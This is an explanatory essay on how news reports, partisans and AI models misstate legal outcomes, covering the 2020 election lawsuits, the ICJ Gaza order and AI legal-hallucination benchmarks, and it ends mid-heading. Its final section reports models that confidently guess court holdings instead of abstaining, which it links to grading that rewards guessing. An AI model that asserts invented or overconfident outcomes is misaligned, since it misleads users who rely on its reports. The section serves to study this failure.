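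In one of Amar's examples, from June 2024, CNN reported that the Court "Appears to Side with Biden Admin" in *Moyle*, the Idaho abortion case that the justices dismissed without deciding. The administration had wanted the Court to affirm the injunction against Idaho's law, not dismiss the case. The headline had some basis, because the dismissal put that injunction back into force, but it implied that the justices agreed with the administration when they had not said so as a Court.

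The other example was *Murthy v. Missouri*. A federal appeals court had ruled that officials violated the First Amendment by urging social media companies to keep what the officials considered misinformation off their platforms. The Supreme Court held that the challengers lacked standing. CNN wrote in its headline that the Court "Allows White House to Press Social Media Companies", and in its first sentence that officials "may continue" to do so. Most readers would take "allows" to mean that the officials had acted lawfully, a question the Court had not considered. The word is defensible as a description of the effect, because the challengers lost the appeals court's ruling in their favour. Amar objected to the headline even though he thinks the officials should win on the First Amendment.

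All of these examples come from critics who went looking for mistakes. They show that both large and specialist outlets make these mistakes, but not how often.

### How the errors get in

Television news has little time to explain procedure. According to a doctoral dissertation by Lisa Matthias, Slotnick and Segal counted 245 network stories about the Court in its 1989 term, and 125 of them lasted 30 seconds or less. At 135 words a minute, the average speaking rate Matthias uses, a 30-second story has about 68 words to name the parties, explain the dispute and say what the Court did. By 1994 the number of stories had fallen to 111, though a smaller share of them, 39%, were that short. Stories about decisions tended to be the shortest, while stories about oral arguments never ran under 30 seconds, so viewers could hear more about the lawyers' arguments than about the ruling.

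A reporter who understands a ruling may not make the final decision about how to describe it. A correspondent quoted in Slotnick and Segal's *Television News and the Supreme Court* recalled being "obliged to change what the Court had said" to satisfy a producer. Newspaper reporters usually don't write their own headlines, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, which may be why an article that describes a refusal correctly can appear under an inaccurate headline.

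Rushed reporting causes a different kind of error. In June 2012 the Supreme Court ruled on the requirement in President Obama's health care law that people have insurance. Chief Justice Roberts first explained that Congress could not impose the requirement under its power to regulate commerce, but later in the opinion upheld it on another ground. CNN reported on the first part and told viewers that the Court had struck down the requirement. According to PBS's *News Outlets Don't All Get Ruling Right*, the network also sent the false report out by email and on Twitter. Although this was a merits ruling, CNN still reported the opposite outcome because it treated one step of the reasoning as the disposition.

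A report can also state the result correctly but miss the ruling's more important effect. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court ruled against people the government had detained in harsh conditions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Adam Liptak, who covers the Court for *The New York Times*, told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that he "basically wrote a story about how the detainees lost". That was accurate, but the ruling also confirmed that every federal civil complaint must contain enough factual detail to make the claim plausible, a requirement that has affected far more people than the detainees' suit did.

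### Larger studies of coverage

Later researchers have used much bigger samples than Slotnick and Segal did, but have mostly measured other things. Zilis, Wedeking and Denison (2017), in *Hitting the "Bullseye" in Supreme Court Coverage*, gathered 1,075 online reports by 29 outlets on the rulings of the 2014 term. They used software to compare how complex and how negative the language was in each report and in the Court's opinion. They treated a large gap on either measure as a sign of poor quality, and found that the gaps varied with the outlet, the case and the size of the majority. This is a reasonable way to detect oversimplification across a thousand articles, but it would miss the *Murthy* headline, because a report can closely match an opinion in tone and complexity while describing a ruling on standing as a ruling on free speech.

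*Beyond the Front Page* (Cota, Houston and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, measures how much four major newspapers covered the Court up to the 2021 term. In the 1970s and 1980s, when the Court heard about 140 to 150 cases a term, at least one of the four reported on roughly 100 of them. That number is now between 30 and 50, mainly because the Court hears fewer cases. Coverage of oral arguments also fell after the Court began streaming them live in 2020. The share of argued cases that *The New York Times* reported on the day of argument fell from 48% to 29% in the 2021 term, and the share for *The Washington Post* fell from 40% to 20%. Other outlets have taken up some of the coverage, but unevenly.

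Cota and colleagues did not test whether accuracy has changed. It may have fallen, since the big newspapers employ specialists and many of the newer sources do not, or it may have improved, because any reporter can now read the opinion online within minutes. Updating Slotnick and Segal's count would settle the question. A researcher could easily take every report of a refusal or a standing dismissal in one term and check whether the reporter said or implied that the Court decided the merits.

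### Rulings as wins and losses

To study how the style of coverage affects audiences, Matthew Hitt and Kathleen Searles analysed more than 1,000 broadcast transcripts about Supreme Court decisions from 1990 to 2010. They looked for what they call the *game frame*, the language of sport and war, with typical phrases such as "bombshell", "curveball" and "won the battle". This kind of coverage became more common over the period, while public support for the Court fell.

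*TV news coverage linked to diminished support for Supreme Court*, from The Journalist's Resource, summarises an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 404 people to watch one of two clips about the same ruling. One clip discussed precedent, the history of the arguments and the consequences for policy, while the other discussed strategy and who had "won". People who saw the second clip were less likely to agree with the decision and less likely to accept it.

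Random assignment makes this good evidence that the style of coverage changed people's reactions. But Hitt and Searles had no group that watched neutral coverage, partly because nearly all real coverage contains some game language, so it is unclear whether the legal clip raised acceptance, the other clip lowered it, or both. They also measured whether people accepted the ruling, not whether they understood it, and someone could accept *CASA* while mistakenly believing that it ended birthright citizenship.

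The result isn't a reason to avoid saying who won, either. "Win", "lose" and related words made up only about a fifth of the game language in the transcripts, and leaving them out hardly changed the trend. The growth came mostly from words about combat and strategy.

Newspapers show a similar pattern. A study described by the Free Speech Center found that political framing of the Court's decisions remained elevated through 2023, and that reading an article framed this way lowered approval of the Court. Such an article might, for instance, call a decision "conservative" rather than "originalist". Originalism is the view that judges should read the Constitution as people understood it when it became law. Here too the study measured approval, which may fall for good reasons. If a decision really was political, a reader who learns this and thinks less of the Court has not misread anything.

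### What people infer from a settlement

Teshome Campbell spent 18 years in prison for murder before a court vacated his conviction. He then sued the city of Champaign, Illinois, and its police, who settled for $3.5 million while denying liability. A council member called the settlement "a business decision" and said it did not reflect on the officers. In *Perceptions of Settlement* (2021), Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship use the case to ask whether the public believes such statements.

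In an initial survey, 265 adults recruited online each read one of five mock news articles about a case that had settled: an insider-trading case brought by the SEC, a computer fraud prosecution that ended in a plea deal, a fatal road accident, a suit over police violence, or a sexual harassment claim against a television station. They rated the defendant's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean more blame. The average rating was 5.02 overall and above neutral in each of the five cases.

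Participants also explained in their own words why the defendant had settled, and could give several reasons. The most common, at 29%, was that the defendant was responsible; one person wrote that "otherwise they wouldn't have a reason to do it". The risk of losing, a wish to limit the punishment or payout, and bad publicity were each mentioned by 27%. Only 14% mentioned the cost or trouble of a trial, 3% a lawyer's advice and 1% insurance, although these often decide whether a defendant settles. One participant noticed that the article gave no amount and wrote that "the mere fact that they settled provides almost zero information", which is close to what one would conclude from Bayes' rule.

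The survey could not show that the settlements caused the blame, because everyone read about a settlement. So the researchers ran an experiment using one story about a truck that hit a pedestrian. They randomly varied whether the pedestrian had only filed suit, had settled, or had won or lost a jury trial. Some of the settlement articles added that the defendant denied responsibility. The defendant was either the driver or the trucking company. After exclusions, 391 people remained.

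| What participants thought had happened | Defendant's responsibility (1–7) | Impression of the pedestrian (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | 4.59 | 4.32 |
| Settlement | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| Jury found for the pedestrian | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| Jury found for the defendant | 3.78 | 3.82 |

In a study by Bregant and colleagues, people blamed a defendant who settled about as much as one who had only been sued and, if anything, less. The researchers conclude that people tend to view a settlement as a sign of responsibility, but it seems that the accusation led people to blame the defendant and settling did not reverse this. The researchers recognise this possibility, warning defendants that the harm may come as early as the complaint.

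Their other comparison, between a settlement and a verdict for the pedestrian, is less reliable than it looks. Many participants misremembered the story, so the researchers grouped people by what they thought had happened. This makes sense for studying how beliefs about an outcome affect blame, but it loses the main benefit of random assignment, because people who are quick to blame may also be quick to remember a settlement as a loss for the defendant. When the researchers grouped people by the article they had actually read, a settlement led to significantly less blame than a verdict for the pedestrian. It is safer to conclude that both outcomes made the defendant look worse than a jury verdict in the defendant's favor did.

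The misremembering may matter more than the ratings. Immediately after reading a short article, only 61% of participants could identify the lawsuit's outcome from five options. Accuracy was highest, at 81%, when the jury had found the defendant liable. A third of those who read about a settlement with no denial thought the defendant had denied responsibility. These were the more careful readers, since the researchers had already removed 158 people who could not identify the plaintiff. Online participants paid a dollar may read less closely than someone with a stake in the case, but they probably read at least as closely as someone scrolling past a headline.

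Whether the defendant was a person or a company made no difference to blame in the main analysis, but it did affect why people thought the defendant had settled. They thought the company was more likely than the driver to have settled to avoid publicity (5.98 against 4.77 on the same scale), on a lawyer's advice (6.33 against 5.90), because insurance would pay (5.33 against 4.73) and because it knew it was responsible (4.68 against 4.10). These comparisons rest on only 92 people, and the differences for insurance and lawyers disappeared when the researchers grouped people by the article they had read. The difference for publicity was by far the largest, and it matches the survey, where 68% of those who read about the television station mentioned publicity, compared with 10% of those who read about the road accident.

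The same researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 US adults and found that people generally understood a settlement as an agreement to end a dispute and knew roughly how common settlements are, though some were confused about the roles of the judge and jury. *Settlementality* (Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship, 2024) reports that a considerable majority of the same respondents said at least three-quarters of disputes would settle in an ideal world, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents also tended to want defendants who settle to admit fault and apologise.

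Those two preferences conflict, because many defendants settle to avoid admitting anything. Someone who expects an admission may find "without admitting wrongdoing" evasive, even though the clause is standard. This last point is a guess, because the survey questions covered general opinions and did not test how people interpret a particular clause.

### Acquittals, dismissals and disclaimers

Applying these findings to other outcomes would be risky. The truck experiment did not include a dismissal, which a reader might treat as a defeat for the claim, a technicality or no news at all. Each reaction would call for a different explanation. Findings about a civil verdict also can't be assumed to hold for an acquittal, because the standard of proof is higher in criminal cases and readers may assume that a guilty person got off.

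When the jury found the defendant not liable, readers' average rating of the defendant's responsibility fell only to 3.78, just below the neutral point, so on average they were close to undecided. They also thought worse of the pedestrian, whose impression rating was about half a point lower than after the other outcomes. This reaction can be as unfair as blaming a defendant for settling, because a losing claimant may have been honest but lacked enough proof.

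Bregant and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people thought criminal defendants who had pleaded guilty were somewhat guiltier than those convicted at trial. They also cite Scherr and colleagues (2020), who found that people think worse of someone who falsely admitted guilt, even after exoneration. Both results suggest that readers give great weight to anything resembling a confession. Neither shows how people interpret dropped charges, which involve no confession and often come with no stated reason.

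The evidence on disclaimers is thin and discouraging. Adding a denial to the settlement article made so little difference that the researchers combined the two versions for most of their analysis. But the denial was a single line from the party with the most to gain, and many readers either missed it or assumed there was one when there wasn't. A neutral sentence explaining that nobody had ruled on who caused the accident might work better, but the researchers did not test one.

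## How opposing sides describe the same outcome

Reporters mostly misdescribe rulings by accident, but the parties to a dispute and their supporters have a reason to prefer a particular description. They can often mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which cases to count or which part of an order to quote. This happened with the lawsuits over the 2020 US presidential election and with South Africa's genocide case against Israel. The evidence that fraud did not change the election result is overwhelming, while the International Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Israel violated the Genocide Convention.

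### Fifteen wins out of how many?

After Donald Trump lost to Joe Biden in November 2020, Trump and his supporters filed dozens of lawsuits over the result and lost nearly all of them. But Vadum (2021), in *Trump Won Two-Thirds of Election Lawsuits Where Merits Considered*, wrote in the Epoch Times that Trump had won most of the cases that mattered. The two-thirds figure came from John Droz, a physicist and activist who had compiled a list of 81 lawsuits with a team of volunteers. Droz set aside 11 suits that plaintiffs had withdrawn or courts had merged with others, and 23 that courts had dismissed for lack of standing or on other grounds. That left 47, of which 25 were still pending. Republicans had won 15 of the other 22, or 68%.

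Funke (2021), in *Trump did not win two-thirds of election lawsuits ‘where merits considered’*, checked the list for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The suits went back to March 2020. One was about a Wisconsin official's Facebook post on absentee voting, and another about collecting signatures for a ballot measure in Colorado. Only three of the 15 wins came in suits filed on or after Election Day, and only one of those concerned the results. In that case, a Pennsylvania judge ruled that the state's chief election official could not give voters three extra days to supply proof of identity. The ruling affected too few ballots to change the outcome. The Trump campaign was a plaintiff in only four of the 15.

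Droz was partly right to exclude the dismissals, because they provide little evidence about fraud, but they are still losses for the plaintiffs. Counting the 23 dismissals as losses lowers the win rate from 15 of 22 to 15 of 45, or one-third, even with all the pre-election suits included. The two-thirds figure roughly measures how often Republicans won when judges decided disputes about the 2020 voting rules on their substance. Most readers would have taken it as evidence about whether someone stole the election.

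The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Vadum had acknowledged that the wins would not necessarily have changed the result, and Droz had said that most of the suits had nothing to do with fraud. The New American's *Courts Are Ruling in Favor of Trump in Election Lawsuits* nevertheless described all 81 as "related to election fraud". It predicted that Trump would win at least 15 of the pending cases, "concluding that there was massive election fraud". The Epoch Times reworded its headline after Funke contacted it.

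### Other ways to count

In *Lost, Not Stolen*, Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 2020 election litigation in six closely contested states. The group of eight conservatives, including former Republican senators and federal judges, counted 64 cases containing 187 separate legal claims. Courts dismissed 20 of the cases before a hearing on the merits, and the plaintiffs dropped another 14 before that stage. The remaining 30 included such a hearing. The group's summary credits Trump's side with a single win, in Pennsylvania.

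The appendices to *Lost, Not Stolen*, however, mark at least six of the 64 cases as pre-election suits and record other small successes. A Nevada judge kept some polling places open later, and a Pennsylvania appeals court excluded 270 provisional ballots. The A-Mark Foundation's *Conservative Case Against Election Fraud* (2022), a summary of the same report, counts three wins in Pennsylvania alone.

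The A-Mark Foundation found four wins and one partial win in its own list of 82 suits. It marked as "Lost" about 20 suits that the plaintiffs had dropped, while Droz did not count dropped suits for either side. One of these dropped suits was a Trump campaign suit seeking better access for its observers in Philadelphia. According to Danforth and colleagues, that case ended in an agreement letting each party send 60 observers, so "lost" is a harsh description.

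In a 2021 analysis that left out suits filed before the election, the think tank Brookings counted judges' votes instead of cases. Of 194 votes in 42 cases, 28 (14%) favoured Trump. Only one of the 28 came from a federal judge, and none came from the 12 federal judges in the sample whom Trump had appointed. Most of the 28 were dissents, so he still lost all but one of the cases.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total | For Trump or Republicans | Share |
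|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droz, as reported by Vadum | Finished suits, excluding dismissals | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| The same list, with dismissals as losses | Finished suits | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| Brookings | Judges' votes in post-election cases | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| A-Mark Foundation | Suits challenging the election | 82 | 4, plus 1 partial | 5% |
| Danforth and colleagues | Suits in six states | 64 | 1 | 2% |

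### Did the courts look at the evidence?

Trump's supporters often said, falsely, that no court had looked at the evidence, and his opponents often said, also falsely, that sixty courts had found no fraud.

Several courts did examine evidence. In *Ward v. Jackson*, an Arizona judge held a trial and considered how accurately officials had copied damaged ballots. The Campaign Legal Center's *Results of Lawsuits Regarding the 2020 Elections* reports that the copying was 99.45% accurate and that the mistakes came from human error, not fraud. A Nevada court ruled that Trump's electors had not proved that machines malfunctioned or that anyone manipulated votes. In Georgia, a judge heard evidence on whether one county had accepted late ballots and found no sign that it had.

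Most of the post-election suits did not produce a finding about fraud. Danforth and colleagues counted 64 cases, of which 34 ended without a hearing on the merits. Some of the other 30 still ended on jurisdictional grounds, without a ruling on the facts. The Campaign Legal Center lists ten post-election cases as decided on the merits, but in several of those the judge also found that the plaintiffs lacked standing or had waited too long. One of the ten was a refusal of a preliminary injunction, which is only a forecast of the final ruling, and others were about the meaning of election law. In the campaign's largest Pennsylvania case, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani told the judge, "This is not a fraud case", so its dismissal is hardly a finding that there was no fraud.

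Politicians have used both careful and careless versions of the second slogan. Congressman Jamie Raskin said that more than 60 courts had validated the election and rejected every claim of fraud, a statement Brookings calls "at best imprecise". Liz Cheney, then a senior House Republican, referred to more than 60 cases and said judges "looked at the evidence in many cases". Her wording is more accurate, though listeners may still come away thinking that judges examined the evidence in all of them.

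The procedural rulings also had serious reasons behind them. Law professor Justin Levitt told Funke that some plaintiffs had challenged voting laws more than a year after legislators passed them, when voters had already relied on them. Sherman and Jacobson (2020) report in *Donald Trump has lost dozens of election lawsuits. Here's why* that judges in other cases said the alleged violation would not justify cancelling votes even if it had happened. For example, evidence that an observer had to stand too far from the counting tables does not show that the ballots on them were illegal.

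Sometimes the plaintiffs had a good argument. In *Bognet v. Boockvar*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania thought the plaintiffs would probably win on one claim about late ballots, but refused to change the rules so close to the election. The Supreme Court later ordered the case dismissed as moot.

A fair summary is that Trump's side lost nearly every post-election suit, often on procedural grounds, and that no court found fraud that could have changed the result.

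### What the recounts and audits found

The dismissals did not settle whether the count was right, but election officials and auditors could check that directly. Most of the results below come from Danforth and colleagues, and the Michigan ballot sample comes from the A-Mark Foundation.

| State | Biden's margin | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,457 | A review by a firm that Republican state senators hired gave Biden 99 more votes and Trump 261 fewer |
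| Georgia | About 11,700 | Officials counted the ballots three times, once by hand, and Biden won each time |
| Michigan | 154,188 | A hand count of 18,000 randomly chosen ballots supported the result |
| Nevada | 33,596 | The Republican Secretary of State reviewed more than 3,000 complaints and found no large-scale fraud |
| Pennsylvania | 80,555 | A sample of more than 45,000 ballots matched the result to within a fraction of a percentage point |
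| Wisconsin | 20,682 | A recount in two counties, which Trump requested, added 255 votes to Biden's lead |

A recount tests whether officials counted the ballots correctly. It can't detect a ballot from someone who had no right to vote, because that ballot looks like any other. Other investigations looked for such ballots. Michigan's Auditor General found 1,616 votes from people who had died by Election Day, most of whom were alive when they sent in their ballots. Together, those votes equaled about 1% of Biden's margin in the state. The Associated Press identified 64 potential fraud cases in Georgia and 26 in Pennsylvania.

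The county that ran the election called the Arizona review poor work in a detailed rebuttal. The review's vote totals are still informative, because the people who commissioned it had hoped for a different answer. *Lost, Not Stolen* is informative for the same reason, as it was written by people who had spent their careers in or around the Republican Party. Together with the counts themselves, these two reports are much stronger evidence about who won than any tally of lawsuits.

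### What the World Court found "plausible"

In December 2023 South Africa accused Israel of committing genocide in Gaza and brought a case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Under the Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A state can therefore kill many civilians, and commit other serious crimes in doing so, without committing genocide. South Africa also asked for provisional measures, which are orders that apply until the court decides the case, including a halt to Israel's military operations.

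In its order of 26 January 2024, the Court concluded that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" were plausible, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. It also found a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before its final ruling. It ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to punish incitement and to allow in humanitarian aid, but it did not order Israel to stop fighting.

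South Africa's foreign ministry announced that the Court had found Israel's actions "plausibly genocidal". Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that the Court had "justly rejected" an attempt to deny Israel the right to defend itself. Each statement had some basis, since the judges granted most of what South Africa asked for but did not order a ceasefire. Yet both described rulings the Court had not made. It had not decided whether Israel's conduct was genocide, and its refusal to order a ceasefire did not mean it accepted Israel's claim of self-defence.

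Joan Donoghue was the Court's president when it issued the order. After leaving office, she told the BBC in April 2024 that the Court "didn't decide that the claim of genocide was plausible". She said it had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim.

Some of Israel's supporters then went too far the other way and treated the order as almost meaningless. If the test were only whether such a right exists, any group the Convention protects would pass it. The judges also discussed the deaths and destruction in Gaza and statements by Israeli officials before finding an urgent risk. They did not all interpret the test the same way. Judge Georg Nolte wrote that South Africa had not plausibly shown that Israel was pursuing the military operation itself with genocidal intent, but he voted for the measures, mainly because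 of the officials' statements.

### Where the Gaza case stands

The Court has not yet ruled on the merits. South Africa filed its full written case in October 2024. Israel's answer was due in July 2025, but the Court extended the deadline twice, and Israel filed on 12 March 2026 (South African Presidency, 2026). On 21 May, the Court set a second round of written arguments, with South Africa's reply due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029 (South African Presidency, *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026*, 2026). A final judgment before 2030 therefore looks unlikely.

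Either side can blame the other for the delay. The South African government has pointed to Israel's two extensions. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case* emphasises that South Africa asked for the second round and that Israel thought it unnecessary. Both accounts are true, but a reader who sees only one will conclude that one side is afraid of a judgment. Headlines can also mislead. allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026) suggests that Israel has yet to respond, although the article mentions the March filing.

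The provisional orders remain binding, and the Court added measures later in 2024. South Africa has since given the Court what it describes as evidence that Israel is not complying, as Amnesty International reported in allAfrica's *Israel/OPT* (2026). Israel says it has taken steps to let aid in. Amnesty also refers to Israel's "genocide" as a fact. A UN commission of inquiry reached the same conclusion in September 2025, but neither organization's conclusion is a ruling by the Court, and Israel rejects both.

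A more recent ruling in another case may matter more. In November 2026 the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The judgment does not decide what Israel did or intended, but *פסיקה דרמטית בהאג*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, says that the judges took a broader approach to intent and that experts think this may help South Africa.

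Earlier genocide cases also show that a provisional order is a poor predictor of the final ruling. The Court issued one against Myanmar in 2020 and eventually found that it had committed genocide. It issued one against Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, in 1993, but found in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, not that it had committed it.

### Recurring devices

The same few devices appear in both disputes, and people on any side can use them.

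| Device | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of denominator | "Trump won two-thirds" | Which cases the count leaves out, and what the rest were about |
| "Technicality" | A suit failed "on a technicality" because it came a year late | Voters had already relied on the law |
| "Cleared" | The ICJ "cleared" Israel by not ordering a ceasefire | The Court has not ruled on the accusation |
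| "Vindicated" | The Pennsylvania identification ruling "vindicated" Trump's fraud claims | The judge ruled on a deadline |
| "Upheld" | The Supreme Court "upheld" Biden's win by refusing to hear challenges | A refusal expresses no view on the merits |
| Silence about later rulings | A Pennsylvania court blocked certification of the state's results | The state's supreme court lifted the order three days later |

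"Technicality" is the most loaded word in the election dispute. It suggests that a good claim failed because of a clerical slip. *2020 presidential election lawsuits* (2021), an earlier version of Droz's list, says that "legal technicalities" such as standing, timing and jurisdiction had stopped 24 of 65 suits.

Leaving out a later ruling is the hardest device to notice, because the account may have been entirely true when it was written. It can also happen by accident. A person who saved an article about the Pennsylvania order on 25 November 2020 would have had an accurate report of a ruling that no longer applied by the end of the month.

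### Why the midpoint is also wrong

No court in the election dispute found fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. A writer who distrusts both slogans and looks for a middle position might write "some courts found fraud and others did not" or "the courts were divided", but both sentences would be false. Averaging the highest and lowest win rates in the table gives 35%, which is meaningless because the two tallies cover different sets of cases.

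In the Gaza case, both governments described a decision on the merits, which the Court had not made. An account halfway between their statements, such as that the Court found Israel "partly responsible" or "leaned towards" a finding of genocide, would therefore also be wrong.

*False balance* means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they are not. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about 53% of a sample of US newspaper articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to it and the view that natural variation alone explained it, though scientists were far from evenly divided. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler told people how many economists agreed and disagreed with various claims. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at distinguishing claims that most economists accepted from claims on which they were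 divided, even though they had seen the numbers.

Of the two election slogans, "No court looked at the evidence" is more misleading. It is wrong about the courts and encourages a false belief about who won. "Sixty courts found no fraud" exaggerates what the courts did, but someone who believes it will still be right that fraud did not decide the election. An answer that only corrected both slogans in the same tone would leave the reader thinking that the result was still in doubt.

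## How accurately AI models report what was decided

AI models repeat many of the mistakes that reporters and partisans make about outcomes, and they can also invent outcomes. Researchers call a model's fluent but false or unsupported statements *hallucinations*. They have measured hallucinations most thoroughly in American case law, where public records usually show who decided a case and how. Less research covers news and science, and almost none of it uses the questions ordinary people ask, such as "did they win?"

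### Fourteen questions about federal cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first large test in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and sent more than 800,000 queries to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. All four models are now obsolete, but the study still matters because people keep quoting its figures, sometimes as evidence for things it didn't measure, and because few later studies cover procedure at all.

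The researchers gave the models fourteen tasks. The four easy ones were to say whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Four harder ones were to give the disposition, a quotation, an authority the opinion cites and, for cases the Supreme Court later overruled, the year it did so. The six hardest were to say whether two cases agree and to state a case's facts, procedural posture, subsequent history, core legal question and central holding.

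The researchers could check answers against a database for nine of the fourteen tasks. On these, GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, at 58%, and Llama 2 the highest, at 88%. This widely quoted range doesn't cover procedural posture, subsequent history or holdings, because answers for those tasks weren't readily available in the databases.

The disposition task comes closest to testing whether a model can identify who won. The researchers left out mixed outcomes, so a model had to choose between "affirmed" and "reversed", and random guessing would have been wrong half the time. GPT-4 was wrong in about 40–45% of Supreme Court cases and almost exactly half of appeals court cases. The other three models did about as well as random guessing at both levels.

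The models made more errors on lower court cases and obscure cases. GPT-4, for example, named the wrong court for 83% of district court cases. Most disputes never get beyond a trial court, so someone asking about a local lawsuit would have gotten worse answers than someone asking about a famous precedent.

### What two contradictory answers prove

For the other five tasks, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its wording and content, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If one answer is that a case reached the appeals court after a jury verdict and the other is that it got there after a dismissal, at least one is false. Two answers that agree may both be false, so this method gives only a lower bound on the error rate.

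The researchers put that lower bound at 49% for a group of tasks that includes procedural posture. Their results for posture alone range from 47% (GPT-4 on Supreme Court cases) to 89% (Llama 2 on district court cases). Each of these figures comes from only 100 cases, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

A contradictory pair may contain one true answer, so the contradiction rate can be higher than the error rate. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and the same wrong one 20% of the time, its two answers will contradict each other in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. GPT-4's 47% is therefore a lower bound on how often at least one of two answers was false. The error rate for single answers is at least half that, or about 24%.

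The true error rate was probably much higher. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) hand-checked 300 of the models' stated holdings from the earlier study against the legal database Westlaw and found only 42 correct. Unless those 300 were unusually bad, the older models were usually wrong about what a court had held.

The contradiction method can seriously understate errors about a case's subsequent history, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score. GPT-4 appeared to do very well on Supreme Court cases, with contradictions in only 8% of pairs, but it tended to answer that the litigation had ended with the Supreme Court's decision. That is often untrue because the Court sends many cases back to lower courts, as it did in *Semtek*.

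### Questions with a false premise

A *false premise* is an untrue statement that a question takes for granted. Dahl and colleagues asked the models about dissents that the named judges had not written and about the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it accepted the premise.

| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling |
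|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Llama 2 was the worst of the four models on questions with recorded answers, but it scored almost perfectly on false-premise questions because it rejected true premises too. It often replied that the case or the judge did not exist, although all of them were real, and the researchers counted that as a successful rejection. In one version of the easy task that asked whether a real case exists, Llama 2 answered "no" every time. A fair test of false premises therefore has to include similar questions whose premises are true.

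### When the model does not know

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used the CaseHOLD question set to measure how often models guess instead of saying they lack an answer. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asks which of five holdings the passage attributes to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions.

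| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | 65% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |
| Jev (returns probabilities, not text) | 30% | 26% |

These models are recent, except for GPT-4o-mini (2024), but most are small and cheap. Demir ran the text-generating ones at their lowest reasoning settings, and they had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't express doubt. The flagship models may do considerably better. Still, many people use cheap, fast models, and the problem is strikingly large given that "none of these" was an option.

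Demir attributes the guessing partly to how developers train and grade models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that always guesses will outscore one that abstains when uncertain. Jev's caution supports that explanation, since its developer trained it to give accurate probabilities. But Jev also rejected about a quarter of the questions that did have a correct holding. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model of Jev's type agreed cut wrong picks from 18% of all questions to 9%, but sent more questions to a human.

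Guessing also produces citations to cases that don't exist. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive models that OpenAI had offered free in ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% with a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so 6.6% isn't a current error rate, but the rise shows that newer models don't always produce fewer false citations. The test counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had a different name, so a real case cited for something it never decided would have passed.

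### Old law and later rulings

A model can also give an answer that used to be right. For decades, the *Chevron* doctrine required American judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), from the law and technology site LLRX, describes how OpenAI's o3 applied the doctrine in a law school exam because its training data ended in May 2024. Someone who asked that model about an agency's powers would have received a well-argued answer based on overruled law.

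Giving the model the newer document helps only if the model interprets it correctly. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of cases in which the Supreme Court had overruled the earlier one. The models were given the full text of each overruling opinion and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882.

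GPT-5 correctly said yes 75% of the time when asked directly whether one case had overruled the other, and wrongly said no for 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown". The correct answer was always yes, so the test can't measure how often the models would report an overruling that didn't happen. Google and OpenAI have replaced both models, but this test remains one of the most direct measures of whether a model can tell how a ruling affects an earlier one.

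Benchmarks can go out of date too. If the answer key comes from old court decisions, a model that correctly applies a newer law loses points. *NitiBench+* (November 2026), a test of Thai law, addresses this by separating current law from outdated law. Searching the law in force helped models about four times as much on repealed provisions as on amended ones, probably because it is easier to notice that a law has been repealed than that its wording has changed. Some models didn't use the search, so it made no difference to their results.

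### Search that finds the wrong thing

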